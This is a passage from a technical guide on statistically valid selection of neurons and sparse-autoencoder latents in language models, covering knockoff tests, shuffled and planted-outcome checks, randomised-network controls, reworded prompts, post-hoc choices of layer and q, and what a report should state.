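Neurons' lack of a fixed identity also affects Z, because Liao and colleagues retrain the network for each λ. Suppose an input has one non-zero weight at each of λ = 1, 2 and 3, and none at higher values. If the weight leads to the same neuron each time, the input's total is 3. If it leads to a different neuron each time, the three values of Z are 1, 2 and 3, and the total is 6. Using the largest λ at which any of the input's weights is non-zero would give 3 in both cases.

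A weight may also vanish at one λ and return at a higher one, since the weights of a neural network need not disappear in a fixed order. One late return can then determine its Z. These problems affect originals and copies equally, so they mainly add noise to the choice of inputs. They matter more for weight removal, which relies on the Z of each weight.

Retraining also takes a lot of computation. Ten runs at each of 50 values of λ would require training 500 networks. Zou and Tian train a single network and change the strength and shape of the penalty every 25 or 50 steps. They average the size of each input's first-layer weights over these settings, and penalise the later layers so that the network can't shrink the first-layer weights and enlarge later ones to compensate. In their experiments, averaging the results of other methods over several random seeds helped little.

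### Using a frozen hidden layer as the input

Hidden neurons have a fixed identity if the researcher stops training the network and treats one layer's activations as the inputs to a new model. The conditional null hypothesis then applies to them as it does to SAE latents.

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Error-Based Knockoffs Inference for Controlled Feature Selection*, describe a test that uses an already trained model and new data. They replace one input with its knockoff copy and count how often the prediction error rises. The statistic Wⱼ is the share of examples with a higher error, minus 0.5. For a hidden layer, the rest of the frozen network can serve as the model. If a neuron is null, replacing it is as likely to raise the error as to lower it. An increase on 124 of 200 prompts would give a one-sided p-value of about 0.0004.

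The published formula needs a correction for neurons that the network ignores. Replacing such a neuron never changes the error, so it gets a score of −0.5 and the smallest possible two-sided p-value. Breaking ties with a coin flip and using one-sided p-values fixes this. The FDR proof also assumes that the null scores are independent, but they may not be. For example, if the model predicts a prompt very well, replacing almost any neuron it uses will raise the error. The p-values remain valid for each neuron separately, so the researcher can use the Benjamini–Yekutieli correction.

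In simulations with a lasso and a target FDR of 20%, Zhao and colleagues found an average FDR of 16% to 20%, but with 2,000 inputs, 52% of the selections were false in the worst of 50 trials. A stricter version of the method limits the chance that more than 20% of the selections are false. Its share of false selections never exceeded 17%, but its power with 2,000 inputs was 0.77, compared with 0.92 for the less strict version.

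Some layers are unsuitable for any conditional test. Each MLP layer in GPT-2 Small computes 3,072 neurons from 768 values, so the other neurons' activations practically determine each neuron's activation. Almost every neuron is therefore null, like the exact copies described earlier, and the researcher would have to test groups of neurons or choose a much smaller set in advance.

The copies must also match the distribution of the layer's activations. *SCOP* (2020), which removes filters from image networks, makes copies of the input images and runs them through the network. This gives copies at every layer without fitting them separately for each one. The swap condition then holds only approximately, because a hidden neuron combines many inputs, and exchanging one neuron with its copy doesn't correspond to exchanging any set of inputs.

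## Checking that the promised error rate holds on a real network

Every guarantee in the earlier sections relies on assumptions about the prompts, the copies or how units depend on each other, and a real network may violate these assumptions. A researcher can test much of this by running the procedure on cases where the right answer is known. It makes sense to start with the quick checks on the error rate and then test what the selected units mean.

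### Shuffle the outcomes

The researcher shuffles the outcomes across prompts, leaves the activations unchanged, and reruns the whole pipeline, including any filtering and tuning. Shuffling breaks every link between the latents and the outcome, so any selection is false, and the FDR is the share of runs that select anything. At q = 0.1, no more than about 10 of 100 runs should select anything, with a standard error of 3 runs. If the true rate is 10%, 16 or more runs will do so only about 4% of the time.

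Some procedures should do much better than this.

| Procedure | Expected result in 100 shuffled runs |
|---|---|
| Benjamini–Hochberg at q = 0.1, independent tests | about 10 non-empty lists |
| e-BH at q = 0.1 | at most about 10 non-empty lists, usually far fewer |
| Knockoff+ at q = 0.1 | about 0.1 non-empty lists |
| Stability selection with a limit of 1 on E[V] | at most about 100 selections in total |

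Knockoff+ can select something only if positive W's outnumber negative ones by at least ten to one above some threshold. If the signs are coin flips, this happens about once in 1,000 runs, usually because the ten largest W's are all positive. Selecting something in two of 100 runs would therefore be strong evidence of a problem.

If prompts share templates, shuffling them one by one hides the dependence that makes the p-values too small. For the 1,020 capital-city prompts, shuffling the 20 templates and the 51 countries as whole blocks avoids this problem. An ablation test has no labels to shuffle, but the researcher can flip the sign of the measured effects on a random half of the prompts, using the same flips for every latent. Flipping makes the effects symmetric, so this check can't reveal errors caused by skewed effects.

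Passing this check is only weak evidence that the error rate holds when some of the selected latents are truly relevant. Even the invalid knockoffs made by shuffling each latent's activations would pass, because no latent is relevant once the outcomes are shuffled.

### Plant an outcome

To test the procedure when some latents matter, the researcher keeps the real activations and generates an artificial outcome from, say, 20 chosen latents, so that all the others are null in the conditional sense. The researcher then repeats this with 100 different sets of 20. The share of selected latents that are null, averaged over the repetitions, estimates the FDR, and the average share of the 20 that the procedure finds estimates its power. If the share of null latents has a standard deviation of 0.1 across repetitions, the estimated FDR has a standard error of 0.01.

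This doesn't work directly for marginal tests, because latents correlated with the planted ones really are associated with the outcome.

The planted outcome should take several forms. Some outcomes should depend only on whether a latent fires, because using only weighted sums of activations would not reveal the failure of Gaussian copies described earlier. The planted effects should also be about as strong as those in the real data, since a procedure can look excellent when effects are easy to find.

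A real behaviour may depend on a feature that no latent represents. Researchers can also test this case using artificial activations whose features are known. To test the scores that researchers use to compare SAEs, Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, created outcomes that depended on known features in SynthSAEBench, such as whether feature 1,347 was active. As a negative control, some outcomes depended on features too rare for the SAEs to be expected to learn.

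Sparse probing with four latents did fairly well. Across the SAEs, its rank correlation with the true quality of the dictionary was 0.76 for single features that the SAE should have learned and 0.23 for the negative control. The Spurious Correlation Removal score measures how much of a probe's bias disappears when the researcher ablates the latents behind it. At the score's usual setting, a perfect SAE, built from the true features, ranked below 11 of the 35 trained ones. A researcher who chose a dictionary by this score could therefore start the selection with a worse dictionary.

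Even a good dictionary detects features imperfectly. In SynthSAEBench, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso treated each latent as a classifier for its best-matching feature. The best SAEs had an average F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of about 0.88, while supervised probes trained on the same activations reached 0.974.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) reports much worse recovery with 3,200 features packed into 100 dimensions. When some features were far more common than others, TopK SAEs recovered 43% of the features, but the other three SAE designs recovered only 7% to 9% while explaining about 71% of the variance. Someone could select latents from such a dictionary within an FDR limit for latents and still learn little about the features. These benchmarks don't test selection rules with an FDR limit, but a researcher could use them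 to count how many selected latents match a planted feature.

### Test the copies with a classifier

If knockoffs fail on planted outcomes, the next step is to check whether the copies are the cause. Blain, Thirion and colleagues (2024) developed a diagnostic for this in *When Knockoffs fail*, based on what Reyero Lobo (2025) calls a classifier two-sample test in a talk. The researcher swaps the originals and copies in half of the prompts, then trains a classifier to recognise those prompts. If the copies satisfy the swap condition, no classifier can do better than 50% on new prompts.

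*Deep Knockoffs* (2018) describes one version that exchanges every variable and another that exchanges a random half. It also gives a measure that needs no training, the share of examples whose nearest neighbour comes from the same group. This share should be about one half as well.

A classifier could easily tell Gaussian copies of SAE latents from the originals, because the copies are never exactly zero. One latent in Enkhbayar's experiment fired on only 5.2% of the sentences. A classifier given only this latent and its copy would be right 97.4% of the time if it labeled whichever value was zero as the original and guessed when neither was zero.

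A visible difference between originals and copies doesn't prove that the FDR is too high. But Blain and colleagues found cases in which invalid copies massively increased false positives, and their diagnostic detected the problem. They restored error control in simulations, including some based on brain-imaging data, by building the copies from a model that predicts each variable from all the others. *DiffKnock* (2025), which generates copies with a diffusion model, warns that its own approximate copies can mildly inflate the FDR and recommends routine swap checks.

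A pass is also weak evidence. With 2,048 test prompts, the classifier's accuracy has a standard error of about 1.1 percentage points, so a true accuracy of 51% would look like chance. But if the best possible classifier could detect the swap of a single null latent 51% of the time, the general FDR bound of Barber and colleagues would exceed 100% for 4,096 sentences. The check catches badly wrong copies, but only planted outcomes can show whether smaller errors matter for the W's that the researcher uses.

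### Run the pipeline on a random network

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time found brain regions that appeared to respond to the emotions in the photographs, because the researchers had deliberately not corrected for multiple comparisons. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* repeats the exercise with BERT, a language model, using randomized weights. Across 300 sentences from film reviews, some components of the random network's activations correlated with sentiment at p < 0.05.

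Those correlations would probably not remain significant after a Bonferroni or Benjamini–Hochberg correction. A harder problem is that a random network still gives each word its own pattern of activity, so a probe can learn to tell "terrible" from "wonderful" even though the network has learned nothing. In a larger experiment with 1,000 sentences, probes on every layer of the trained BERT predicted sentiment better than chance, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 randomised versions of the network. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers did significantly better than those on the randomised versions.

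The limit of 10 runs in 100 doesn't apply here. A latent that fires on "terrible" really is associated with sentiment, even in a random network, so a valid procedure should select it. This check tests whether the selection reflects something the network learned. The researcher compares a statistic, such as the accuracy of a probe on the selected latents, with its values on randomised networks. Twenty randomised networks are enough to reach a p-value below 0.05, since the smallest possible value is then 1/21, or about 0.048.

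Each randomised network also needs its own SAE. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on trained and randomised Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They had a language model describe 100 latents from each SAE, then tested how well the descriptions predicted where the latents fired. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised networks overlapped. The scores fell to near chance only when the researchers replaced each word's input with new noise every time the word appeared. The trained and randomised versions of the smallest model were easier to tell apart.

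The latents themselves did differ. In the trained networks, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of words, while those in randomised networks mostly kept responding to one or a few. The stability of latents across training runs also distinguishes trained from randomised networks. In the earlier study by Gerasimov and colleagues, it collapsed on a random GPT-2.

Korznikov and colleagues instead kept the trained network and restricted parts of the SAE to random values. On Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, these SAEs scored nearly as well as fully trained ones: 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 for targeted edits. One version was only partly random, because each direction could move until its cosine with its random starting direction was 0.8, which allows a learned component of length 0.6. Even so, good scores on these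 tests are poor evidence that an SAE has learned the network's features.

### Use new prompts and change the wording

Repeating the selection on new prompts from the same source shows how much of the list was due to chance. The researcher should not expect every latent to pass again. If 90% of the latents on the list are relevant and a follow-up test at the 5% level has 80% power, about 72.5% of the list will pass. The Jaccard index between the old and new lists is harder to interpret because it depends on their length, as it does for circuits.

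If surface cues in the prompts caused a mistake, new prompts with the same cues will reproduce it. Ma, Liang and colleagues tested for such mistakes in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (ICML 2026). In each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, they selected the 100 latents whose activations had the largest standardised difference between step-by-step reasoning and ordinary web text.

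In the 14 main combinations, the average difference was between 0.675 and 1.043 standard deviations. With 1,000 texts of each kind, a difference of 0.675 is about 15 standard errors, so a latent with that difference would easily pass a Bonferroni test. The association is real, but the latent may be responding to words that often accompany reasoning, such as "wait" or "therefore".

Ma and colleagues took a few of the words or phrases that most activated each latent and inserted them into ordinary text. This significantly raised the activation of 45% to 90% of the latents, depending on the combination. For each latent, they tried several ways of inserting the words and counted only the strongest result, which exaggerates weak effects. But 614 of the 1,400 latents in the main combinations (44%) showed a large effect of at least 0.8 standard deviations.

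The insertions had little effect on 364 latents. For 248 of these, the researchers asked another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, to guess what activated the latent. Gemini then wrote non-reasoning texts that should activate the latent and paraphrases of reasoning that should not. None of the 248 qualified as a genuine reasoning latent. Many responded to openings such as "Let's break down".

The test was strict, since the model searching for counterexamples had up to ten rounds to find them. No latent is known to represent reasoning, so there was no way to check that one would pass the test. Reasoning may also be spread over many latents, as Ma and colleagues acknowledge. In one case, steering with a latent at twice its highest activation cut accuracy on a set of science questions from 37.9% to 13.6%. A latent can therefore fail as a detector of reasoning and still affect the steered model's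 answers, although an edit that large may just disrupt the model.

A researcher can run a similar test by adding the suspected cue words equally to both kinds of text and repeating the selection. The selection should then leave out latents that respond only to those words.

### Choices made after seeing the results

The guarantees assume that the researcher fixed the layer, the SAE, the candidates and q in advance, or chose them without using the outcomes. Suppose a researcher runs the selection at q = 0.1 on each of 12 layers and reports the layer with the longest list. If every latent is null and the layers are independent, the chance that at least one list is non-empty can be as high as 72%. Real layers have similar activations, so the chance is probably lower. The researcher can measure it by repeating the choice of layer in each shuffled run.

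Splitting the data avoids the problem. The researcher uses one part of the prompts to choose the layer, the SAE, the filter and q, then runs the selection once on the other part. Prompts from the same template have to go in the same part. The parts can be unequal, as they were for Guo and colleagues. Running the selection on half the prompts lowers the expected z-scores by about 29%, which makes weak effects harder to detect. Splitting no longer protects against the problem if the researcher looks at the second part, changes the pipeline and runs it there again.

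A joint correction uses all the prompts. With 12 layers, the researcher can run each selection at q/12, or 0.0083, and report any one of the 12 lists. The share of false selections in the reported list can't exceed the sum of those shares over all 12 lists, and the expected value of that sum is at most q. This correction works better with Benjamini–Hochberg than with knockoff+, which can't return anything at 0.0083 unless it selects at least 120 latents in a layer.

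The researcher can also pool the p-values from all layers and apply one correction, but then has to report the combined list, because the error rate within a single layer can be much higher. For example, if 10 of 100 selections are false and all 10 come from a layer that contributed 15, two thirds of that layer's selections are false.

Choosing q afterwards is a separate problem. Suppose every latent is null and the researcher reports the smallest q among 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2 that gives a non-empty list. With independent tests, Benjamini–Hochberg first selects something at 0.05 in 5% of cases, at 0.1 in another 5%, and at 0.2 in another 10%. The false share of these lists is 20, 10 and 5 times the reported q. Counting empty lists as zero, the average ratio is

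0.05 × 20 + 0.05 × 10 + 0.10 × 5 = 2

If the researcher fixes q in advance, the average ratio is at most 1. With the e-BH rule, this bound holds even when the researcher chooses q after seeing the e-values, because the inequality in the rule's proof holds for every q at once.

### What to report

A reader can judge a selection only if the report states the following:

- **The claim.** The report should give the null hypothesis, the outcome or edit, and the source of the prompts. It should also say whether the conclusion concerns association or the effect of an edit.
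- **The data.** The number of prompts should come with the number of independent templates or other groups behind them.
- **The candidates.** The reader needs the network, the layer, the SAE and its L0, the number of candidates, and the data used to choose them.
- **The error limit.** The report should say whether the limit applies to the FDR, E[V] or another quantity, and list the assumptions behind it.
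- **Everything tried.** This includes other layers, SAEs, filters, random seeds and values of q, even if they selected nothing.
- **The scores.** A full list of scores lets others apply a different threshold. For knockoffs, it also shows how many latents scored at or below minus the threshold.
- **The checks.** For shuffled outcomes, the report should give the number of runs and of non-empty lists. For planted outcomes, it should give the false share, the power and the way the researcher generated the outcome. Results from randomised networks and reworded prompts belong here too, including any that count against the claim.
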